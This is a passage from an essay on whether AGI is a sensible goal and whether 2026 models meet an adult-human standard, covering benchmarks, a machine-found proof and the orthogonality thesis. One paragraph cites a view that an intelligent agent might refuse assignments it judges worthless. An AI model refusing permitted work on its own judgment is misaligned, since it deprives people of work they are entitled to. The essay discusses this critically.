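- Presuming value-neutrality means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value, as when theorists define "universal intelligence" without asking which abilities are worth having.
- In the goal lottery, money, prestige or luck determines the goal, as when researchers compete for top scores on benchmarks that poorly reflect real use.
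- Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. Engineers cannot test a "universal" system under its normal working conditions, for example, because nobody has specified any.
- Normalised exclusion means leaving the people a system affects, and experts from other fields, out of decisions about it. One example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted for more than eight years after people first identified it.

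Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more kinds of people help choose them. They would also spread computing power more evenly among approaches. A goal such as "miss fewer tumours in breast scans at small hospitals" would fit their advice. Anyone can check whether a system achieves it, and hospitals can discuss whether it is worth the money. If the field must have a single overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

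The traps are real, but it is unclear how much the pursuit of AGI contributes to them. The gorilla mistake came to light in 2015, when most of the field was working on narrow tasks, and researchers on narrow tasks chase benchmark scores too. The proposed goal is also vaguer than AGI, because people disagree far more about what benefits human beings than about whether a machine can remember yesterday's conversation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they doubt this would be enough because the term's cultural significance now encourages hype however carefully researchers define it.

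### The case for one ambitious goal

In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked what incentive anyone has to duplicate an entire human when it is hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well, such as driving. He compared the idea to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which may be physically possible but would be extremely difficult to make and of doubtful benefit.

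Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replies by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic of the general-purpose computer, who asks why anybody would want a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations when each of these is hard enough already. Aaronson thinks the sceptic would have given engineers good practical advice at the start of a century of work, but made a bad argument against the device they eventually built.

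The general-purpose computer succeeded because those very different tasks can all be turned into computation. The best argument for aiming at AGI is that the tasks of an adult mind may also have something in common, which would make one good learning method more useful than a thousand separate tools. The history of machine learning gives this some support. Goldblum and colleagues point out that researchers used to design separate methods for separate tasks, and that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, can now handle images, language and tables of data.

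A broad goal also makes it harder to succeed by a trick. Many early AI researchers hoped a machine that played chess well would reveal how minds work. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it revealed very little about minds. A machine that had to match an adult at everything could not rely on a method that only works for chess.

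History also supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in another way. For decades the field neglected neural networks, which are widely used today, while companies invested in expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules. If everybody pursues the same approach, they can all be wrong. That is a reason to try many methods, but researchers can do so while sharing a goal, just as cancer researchers work on surgery, drugs and vaccines.

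The main conflict is over resources. A company that spends a billion dollars training one enormous model cannot spend the same money on a hundred specific projects. Whether it has chosen well depends largely on how many of those projects the model can help with.

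## What the AI systems of 2026 show

People can now test how much a single model can do, instead of only arguing about it. By the autumn of 2026, some prominent people thought that a machine with human-level general intelligence already existed.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

The most careful version of this claim appeared in the journal *Nature* in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the answer is yes. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people, since nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists their three tiers of evidence:

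- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. On the first tier, other researchers found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual human.

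In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, philosophers discussed Chen and colleagues' answers to objections. One objection is that an LLM needs vastly more text than a child to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but learning is itself one of an adult's abilities, so a very slow learner does lack something.

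Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that a large enough table of stored replies could hold any typed conversation without being at all intelligent. In his view, we have to consider how a system produces its answers as well as whether they are good. Maudlin knows that nobody could build such a table, and the adult-human standard is about ability in any case. But his example raises the practical question of how much LLMs work things out and how much they repeat answers from their training data.

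Vannacci's reply, *AI and the human mind* (2026), also published in *Nature*, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can already explain what LLMs do as the statistical prediction of tokens. He would call a machine intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of signals between cells, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because it describes how the network was trained, not how the trained network solves a particular problem.

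The bolder claims came in September, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

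Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is no evidence against Astra being AGI, because AGI only has to match an ordinary adult.

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test. It found good evidence for several abilities, but nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the others. It had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. It also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. In the same month, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but it used a more capable internal model to find the proof. The result therefore does not show that OpenAI has a single system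 that can both prove such theorems and run a computer.

### Learning a game without instructions

Brockman emphasized ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize foundation, more than any other. It puts a player into a simple two-dimensional game without explaining the rules or the aim. The player has to try things, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished. A model loses marks if it needs more actions than that, so it cannot do well by trying actions at random until something works.

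This answers Maudlin's question fairly directly, because ARC Prize reports its main scores on unpublished games, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions. The test is also relevant to another reader's suggestion on Daily Nous that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations.

The early results were dreadful. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test software, and 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning between steps. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for newer results:

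| Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, at 81.2 per cent.

The gap comes from what the model can remember during a game. A modern LLM writes out private reasoning before it chooses a move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but the software also dropped the oldest part of this record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, and the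 model wrote a sixth as much.

The software let Astra keep its own ideas about the games but gave it no new ones, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right ("harness" is the usual word for such software). The people in ARC Prize's study also kept their train of thought between moves, so 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with them. The lower figure is more useful for comparing models from different companies, and it also measures how well a model writes notes for a reader who remembers nothing else. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under the conditions that produced the lower figure.

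Astra also learned the games quickly. With its reasoning retained, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand for its notes, which recorded where things were and which moves to make next. Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but that forecast proved wrong after about six months.

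ARC Prize does not think Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Keeping the games secret prevents memorisation, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The foundation is preparing a fourth version, which Faisal says will test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas.

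### Memory that outlasts the task

Learning a game quickly and remembering it a year later are different abilities. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's total score was about twice GPT-4's 27 per cent, but it still scored zero for storing new memories. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after release. What it learns from a user goes into its context, the text it is processing at the time, and is lost when that text is gone unless a program saves it.

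Saved notes can help an AI system considerably. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a freely available LLM and runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. As it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, it saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable small programs to files, which it can consult after the original text has dropped out of its context. The system never adjusts its weights to the test games, yet it scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, with nine hours for the whole set.

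However, while notes work well for facts and explicit rules, they work badly for the know-how that Dreyfus described. Nobody becomes a good violinist just by rereading notes from past lessons. Notes also pile up, so there is more and more to reread. A doctor with twenty years' experience doesn't have to reread all her old case notes before seeing the next patient, because the experience has changed how she thinks.

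Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what one already knows. Developers can retrain a model on new material, but this can damage its old skills, and retraining one model for all its users is not the same as learning one person's job by doing it. I think the lack of continual learning is the best reason to deny that the systems of 2026 meet the adult-human standard. The results on ARC-AGI-3 do not answer this objection, because no game lasts long enough to need that kind of memory.

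Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that a person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent. That is right by their definition, which requires only "almost all" of what a human can do, whereas the adult-human standard requires all of it. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about this difference, which more test scores won't settle.

### A famous proof and ordinary office work

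In February, Chen and colleagues did not say that any LLM had reached their third tier, revolutionary breakthroughs, but one has since done so, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one particular line. It follows that the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

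Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. All the code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
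4. Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

The last check guards against a fault in Lean itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate set of checks on all 175,187 files and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A mathematician helped, so the proof is evidence of what Claude can do with expert guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reports that the work took months of repeated attempts under Alpöge's direction. Models can also do a good deal with very little help. In the same collection, *Quanta Magazine* contrasts the work on the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI also fully formalized its Navier-Stokes result in Lean, Computational Complexity reported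 in September. Goertzel's remark about the missing creative spark now looks less convincing, since mathematicians are already discussing what the new ideas in the Riemann proof might lead to.

The best systems, then, reason far better than an ordinary adult, and they probably know far more too. Astra, using tools, scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. Hardly anyone could answer half the questions outside their own field.

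OpenAI reports lower scores for Astra on everyday work than on advanced mathematics. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests how well AI can automate work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent, taking roughly 75 minutes.

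These percentages are not on a common scale, and 41.4 per cent cannot be read as "less than half as good as a person" without a human score to compare it with. Still, it is surprising at first that a machine should do better at research mathematics than at office work. This may be partly because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the solver can correct mistakes. Office instructions are often incomplete, and some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong customer, cannot be undone.

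Small errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.957, and it never notices its mistakes. Its chance of finishing the job correctly is:

0.957²⁰ ≈ 0.415

So an agent that was right nearly 96 per cent of the time at each step would still fail most of its jobs. I don't know whether this happens on AutomationBench, but it shows how a system that is excellent at each part of a job could still be unreliable at completing it.

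### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A test from Google measures this sort of unreliability directly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of a panel of recent models got it wrong at least once and at least three people out of four got it right. They then wrote close variants of each one, changing names or colours but not the reasoning required. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

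Each of 18 models tried every question six times, without tools. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen times in a row. By this measure the same five averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63 per cent, although it was less than seven points behind Astra on single tries.

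The drop is partly arithmetic. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were random, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The best models do much better because their errors cluster on a few questions. But failing one question was only weakly linked to failing its close variants. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question about the position of objects and had little trouble with the other three. The models seem more likely to have the ability and use it inconsistently than to lack it.

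Walsh's prediction probably still holds, since these are the kind of trivial failures he had in mind. But people make mistakes too. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, a single human rater was right 90.8 per cent of the time, and the reviewer attributed all the errors to the raters rather than to unclear questions. The best models were therefore more accurate than the raters, even though the exam's designers had chosen questions that people get right and models get wrong. Nobody measured the raters' consistency, because each answered a question only once and never saw the variants. If their mistakes were random, a rater would get all four questions in a family right about 68 per cent of the time (0.908⁴), even on a single pass. So although the models are not perfectly reliable, the exam does not show that they are less reliable than people.

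It also shows that the models are weak at vision. About 73 per cent of their wrong answers came from misreading pictures, often by miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic, where the models did best. Longer reasoning hardly improves a model's performance on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its consistency score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones.

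Another comparison of people and models on questions about pictures is more favourable to the models. *HumanVQA* (2026) judged answers against the one most people gave when they knew the question as they looked. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed only 28 items that people got right, and every model in the study got at least 32 right that people missed. Of the 518 items that nearly everybody found easy, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. If machines were simply unable to see as people do, they should have shared far more failures. Perception is therefore a weaker objection than memory, though it still needs to improve, since a system can sometimes miscount a bunch of keys.

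### What leaked answers can explain

Landgrebe and Smith think scores like these prove very little. Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. A fix counts as correct if the software then passes its own tests. Companies advertised scores of nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of problems that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

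The second finding is an example of contamination, where test questions or answers have got into the training data. The model may then be remembering rather than reasoning. Researchers built a new version of the test, SWE-bench Pro, partly from code that was not public. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, although comparable models had scored over 70 per cent on the old version. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop.

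The audit shows that the flaws could make the score too high or too low. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked, which made the models look worse than they were. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect unusually many bad tests.

Landgrebe and Smith have other complaints. A review of 55 studies found no dependable way to detect contamination. Models that grade other models tend to favour long answers, whether or not the answers are right. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried out many versions of a model and published only the best. All this fits the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Company announcements also deserve some suspicion, because their figures can change after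 publication. *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra, and The Next Web reports that five figures had changed. The published rate of false statements for Astra went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back.

These criticisms apply most strongly to tests with a fixed, public set of questions, including many of the best-known tests of knowledge and programming. They apply less to Humanity's First Exam, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and have kept about 80 per cent of them private. A model graded the answers, but it compared each one with a reference, and an audit of the answers it had marked wrong found that only 3 per cent might have been right. The criticisms also apply less to ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on hidden tasks to limit this problem. Training on similar games may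 still have raised the scores, but how much that matters depends on how similar the games were, and people also get better at puzzles with practice.

These criticisms do not apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The answer could not have leaked, because nobody had it. A persuasive style makes no difference to a program that checks each step of a proof, and the mathematical community, not an AI company, had written the formal statement before the proof existed. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that mathematics is only one ability. They also concede that their thesis gets no support from bad tests, which do not show that machines lack the abilities in question.

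### How the predictions of impossibility fared

Some of the impossibility arguments do not rule out any of these results. For example, the Riemann proof does not refute Lucas and Penrose, because it is a derivation from fixed axioms, and they always accepted that machines could produce those. But anyone who took their argument to mean that machines could not do deep mathematics was wrong.

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that the AI systems of the next few decades would be "decoys" that fail any proper test. Kelly and colleagues looked for absurd failures and deliberately kept the questions that caused them. They found some, as van Rooij would expect, but the best models made fewer errors than the human raters. It is hard to say what a proper test would be if these models still count as decoys.

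ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test of Dreyfus's point about relevance. The player has to discover which objects matter and what the aim is, and systems without bodies or needs now do this well. Kelly and colleagues still found traces of the weakness Dreyfus described. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model either gave the textbook solution to a familiar riddle despite a change to a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. People in a hurry make these mistakes too, but they are a problem in a system that people want to leave unsupervised.

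Landgrebe and Smith's forecast about unfamiliar token sequences was for tests whose material is hidden during training and constantly renewed. As worded, the forecast has failed, because Astra had learned nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games a month before they published it. They can reply that they meant material from non-ergodic processes, and that games with fixed rules are nothing like the real world. The distinction is fair, and a score of 41.4 per cent for automating work suggests that messier tasks are harder. But their claim is then about tests that nobody has yet run. One such test would be to put a machine and a new employee in the same job for a year, change the products and rules as real firms do, and see which was more useful at the end.

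## The claim that human unwisdom counts against such a machine, and the reply

Some people think human failings are a reason not to want AGI at all. Adult humans are biased, short-sighted, tribal and sometimes cruel, they argue, so a machine with everything that an adult mind has would have these flaws as well as our abilities, just as a skilled new employee may also hold grudges and favour her friends.

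The machine would probably also do more damage than a person with the same faults. A bank manager who is biased against one part of town can turn down a few hundred loans a year, and a colleague may eventually overrule him. A program with the same bias could decide every application the bank receives, and if the only other reviewers were copies of it, they would share the bias and wouldn't correct its decisions.

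### A claim from informal debate

People mostly make this claim in blog posts, comment threads and conversation, and it is hard to find anyone who has worked it out at length. Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks, comes close to it in *ai versus the clumsy human mind*, where he calls the human mind "pretty flawed". He mentions its shaky memory, weak self-control, confirmation bias (noticing mainly the evidence that fits what one already believes) and anchoring (letting the first number one hears pull one's estimate towards it). He doesn't want AI to copy the mind in every detail, because "We already have 8 billion human minds, many pretty problematic".

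But Marcus is not against AGI. In the same post he says that it should be like the computer in *Star Trek*, which knows a great deal, reasons well and doesn't make things up. He later signed the adult-human definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. There is no contradiction here, since he wants a machine that has the abilities of the human mind without its flaws. Anyone who thinks such a machine is possible has already rejected part of the claim, which has four steps:

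1. Adult humans have many unwise traits.
2. AGI would have everything that an adult mind has.
3. So AGI would have those traits, with more speed and reach.
4. Nobody should want such a machine.

Few people would dispute the first step, but the fourth depends on what the machine is for. Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?* reports quick answers from several experts at a conference held by GoodAI, a Prague company. Tomas Mikolov, then at Facebook, hoped that human-level AI would help to guide humanity. A machine as unwise as the people it guided would be a poor guide. Ryota Kanai, who runs the company ARAYA, wanted it "To understand ourselves". For that purpose, a machine with human faults might be more useful than one without them, just as medical researchers breed mice with human diseases.

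The mistake is in the second step.

### The reply and where it came from

Under the adult-human standard, AGI has all the cognitive abilities of an adult, but these are only part of an adult mind. Hendrycks and colleagues divide their ten abilities into dozens of narrower ones, such as deduction, planning, recalling a story and keeping a beat. They do not include vanity, cruelty or loyalty to one's own side. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) drew up another list of ten from psychology and neuroscience, which also consists of abilities. A machine could therefore get full marks on either list without being vain, cruel or partisan.

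Turing gave part of this reply in 1950. In his imitation game the machine has to pass for a human, so human faults do matter. Some people objected that an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums, because it would be too accurate. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes". One of his sample exchanges may be an example. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing does not point out the error, so it could instead be a joke or a slip.

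The machine needs extra programming to be as bad at arithmetic as a person. Turing was tempted to reply to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes with "Are they any the worse for that?" The adult-human standard does not require the machine to pass as human, so its engineers can leave out the extra programming.

But Turing thought that a machine would still make errors. He distinguished errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from experience will sometimes make the second kind. A child who has met only friendly dogs may reasonably but wrongly conclude that all dogs are friendly. Engineers cannot remove every error of this kind, because such errors come from limited evidence rather than from being human.

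John McCarthy, one of the four researchers who proposed the Dartmouth summer study, applied similar reasoning to emotions. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he rejected some writers' claim that any sufficiently intelligent robot would automatically have emotions similar to ours. He thought that people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of, and that emotions influence which ideas those are. Anger, for example, brings to mind the person one is angry with and ways of attacking him. In his account, hormones do this by opening chemical gates that let in whole classes of beliefs at once, a mechanism we inherited from our animal ancestors.

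An engineer could imitate fear with a program that kept a number for its level of fear and used that number to control which sentences entered its short-term memory. McCarthy argued that somebody would have to build this on purpose, with "a special effort" beyond what intelligence requires. He advised against it because a robot that has to deal with danger should make that one of its goals and weigh it against the others, whereas a robot that panics reacts to the danger directly.

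McCarthy was thinking of programs whose makers put in every mechanism by hand. With a machine that learns from human writing, the special effort might instead go into keeping human faults out. But the definition of AGI doesn't require those faults, however the machine gets its abilities.

### Three smokers

"Unwise" covers several different things, and the reply does not work equally well for all of them. Consider three colleagues who each smoke twenty cigarettes a day:

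- Maria thinks the risk is small, because her grandfather smoked all his life and died at 93.
- Tom knows the risk exactly, but doesn't care what happens to him after he turns sixty.
- Priya knows the risk, cares about it, decided in January to stop, and is lighting another one.

Maria has made an error of reasoning, Tom has a bad goal (or at least one most people would think foolish), and Priya lacks self-control, though an observer might call all three short-sighted. Better statistics might help Maria but would not help Tom or Priya.

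Many traits combine an aim with errors. Tribal loyalty includes the aim that one's own side should do well, but usually also errors such as believing any bad story about the other side. To find out whether a trait affects what a machine can do, one has to separate the aim from the errors.

### Errors of reasoning and the taxicab problem

Psychologists have used a problem about taxicabs to study one error of reasoning. A cab causes an accident at night and drives off. In that city, 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he names each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. What is the probability that the cab was blue?

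It helps to imagine 1,000 such accidents, with cabs of each colour involved in proportion to their numbers:

| Real colour | Accidents | Witness says blue | Witness says green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Green | 850 | 170 | 680 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 710 |

The witness says "blue" 290 times and is right in 120 of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

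P(blue, given that he says blue) = (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

So the cab was more likely green, even though a fairly reliable witness says it was blue. There are so many green cabs that his mistakes about them outnumber his correct sightings of blue ones. A court that always blamed the blue company on such evidence would be wrong in about 59 cases out of 100.

Most people get this wrong. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that the median and most common answers are both typically 80 per cent, which is the witness's accuracy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) used the same problem with the colours swapped. In her sample, 36 per cent of people answered 80 per cent, and only about 10 per cent gave an answer near 41 per cent.

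The figure of 41 per cent assumes that the witness is as accurate in the street as he was in the court's test. In the version in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*, that test uses equal numbers of blue and green cabs. A witness who knew that blue cabs were rare might be more reluctant to report one in the street, so his report would deserve more trust. But people who answer 80 per cent do not seem to have this in mind. Bar-Hillel describes an earlier study that offered people three reasoned statements about which information was relevant. Half of them chose the statement that only the witness's report mattered, although another correctly explained why the proportion of blue cabs mattered too.

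People can use the proportion of cabs when they think it matters. Tversky and Kahneman found that almost everyone answered 15 per cent when there was no witness. They also tried a version in which the two companies were equally large but green cabs had 85 per cent of the accidents. The calculation is the same, but the median answer fell to 60 per cent, presumably because the new fact suggests that green cabs have reckless drivers.

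Experts make the mistake in their own field too. Tversky and Kahneman report that other researchers told 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it that wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. The researchers asked how likely it is that somebody who tests positive has the disease. The most common answer was 95 per cent, and only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, which is about 2 per cent. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones would test positive, along with the one who is ill.

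A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 95 per cent when it is really 2 per cent will frighten many healthy people and may treat some of them. Such errors of reasoning lower capability, so it is wrong to say of them that unwise traits have no bearing on it. Hendrycks and colleagues' list includes probability under mathematics and the discovery of underlying principles under reasoning, and a machine that made these errors would lose marks for them.

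This doesn't support the original claim. Engineers who want a capable machine have a reason to remove any error that makes it less capable, and correcting the error in the taxicab problem takes one line of arithmetic. AGI only has to match an adult, so a machine that got the taxicab problem wrong as often as adults do could still qualify, but the standard doesn't require it to make such errors.

A more serious difficulty is that some errors may be a consequence of useful shortcuts. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Imagining and building wise machines* that many human biases are side effects of having to conserve scarce mental resources. Bar-Hillel's explanation of the taxicab answers fits this quite well. She thinks people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the top-ranked item dominate. This produces the wrong answer in the cab problem, but in everyday life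 it often saves time and does little harm.

A machine with far more computing power might not need the shortcuts people use. But as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, computing costs money, and rules of thumb also help machines when information is missing. AGI would probably have some biases of its own, which might not resemble ours.

### Bad aims and the orthogonality thesis

People can be cruel without lacking ability. To frighten somebody effectively, a bully has to know what the victim is afraid of, and a nurse uses the same ability to calm a patient. Hendrycks and colleagues call this theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and they count it under reasoning, so the bully and the nurse could get the same marks for it.

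Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. The standard formula for a rational choice shows why the two can vary separately. The agent picks the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

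Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

P is the probability the agent assigns to each outcome if it takes action a, and U is how much it values that outcome. More accurate predictions, or a better search through the possible actions, make the agent more intelligent. Changing U changes the agent's aims but not its skill. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will apply the same skill to losing.

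Bostrom says an artificial mind could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thinks it might be even less like us than an alien would be. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food and injury, and if its species were social, it might be loyal to its own group. An artificial mind need not care about any of this, which is the most direct form of the reply to someone worried about human tribalism.

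Bostrom accepts that the thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical ideals such as AIXI and as real physical systems.

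*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) instead questions the definition of intelligence, proposing that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could itself be a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability might refuse an assignment it thought worthless. On this view, a machine that never questioned its paperclip quota would lack this ability, and some bad aims would lower capability after all.

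Bostrom's answer uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would rather face agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man can still be very good at planning, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. An agent could therefore lack what this man lacks, whatever we call it, and still be very effective.

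The adult-human standard gives *Unsocial Intelligence* a little more support, because adults can reconsider their goals. Lawyers sometimes decide that their work is pointless and retrain as teachers. A machine that could not follow the reasons for such a decision would lack an ability that adults have. However, a person can follow every argument for kindness and stay unkind, so the ability to judge goals does not guarantee good goals.

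More recently, Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis does not apply to LLMs, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He also thinks that no real intelligence could do without such values. A system facing an open world has too many possible actions and outcomes to evaluate them all, and values let it concentrate on the few that matter. This is close to Dreyfus's point about relevance.

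Heylighen may be right about how LLMs acquire their values, but this does not conflict with Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible. A link between knowledge and values in systems trained on human writing would be a fact about one way of making agents. The argument from relevance is harder to dismiss, since a capable machine does need to know what matters in a situation. But it could know what matters to people without caring about it, just as a con artist knows that his victim's savings matter to her and takes them anyway.

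### Failures of self-command

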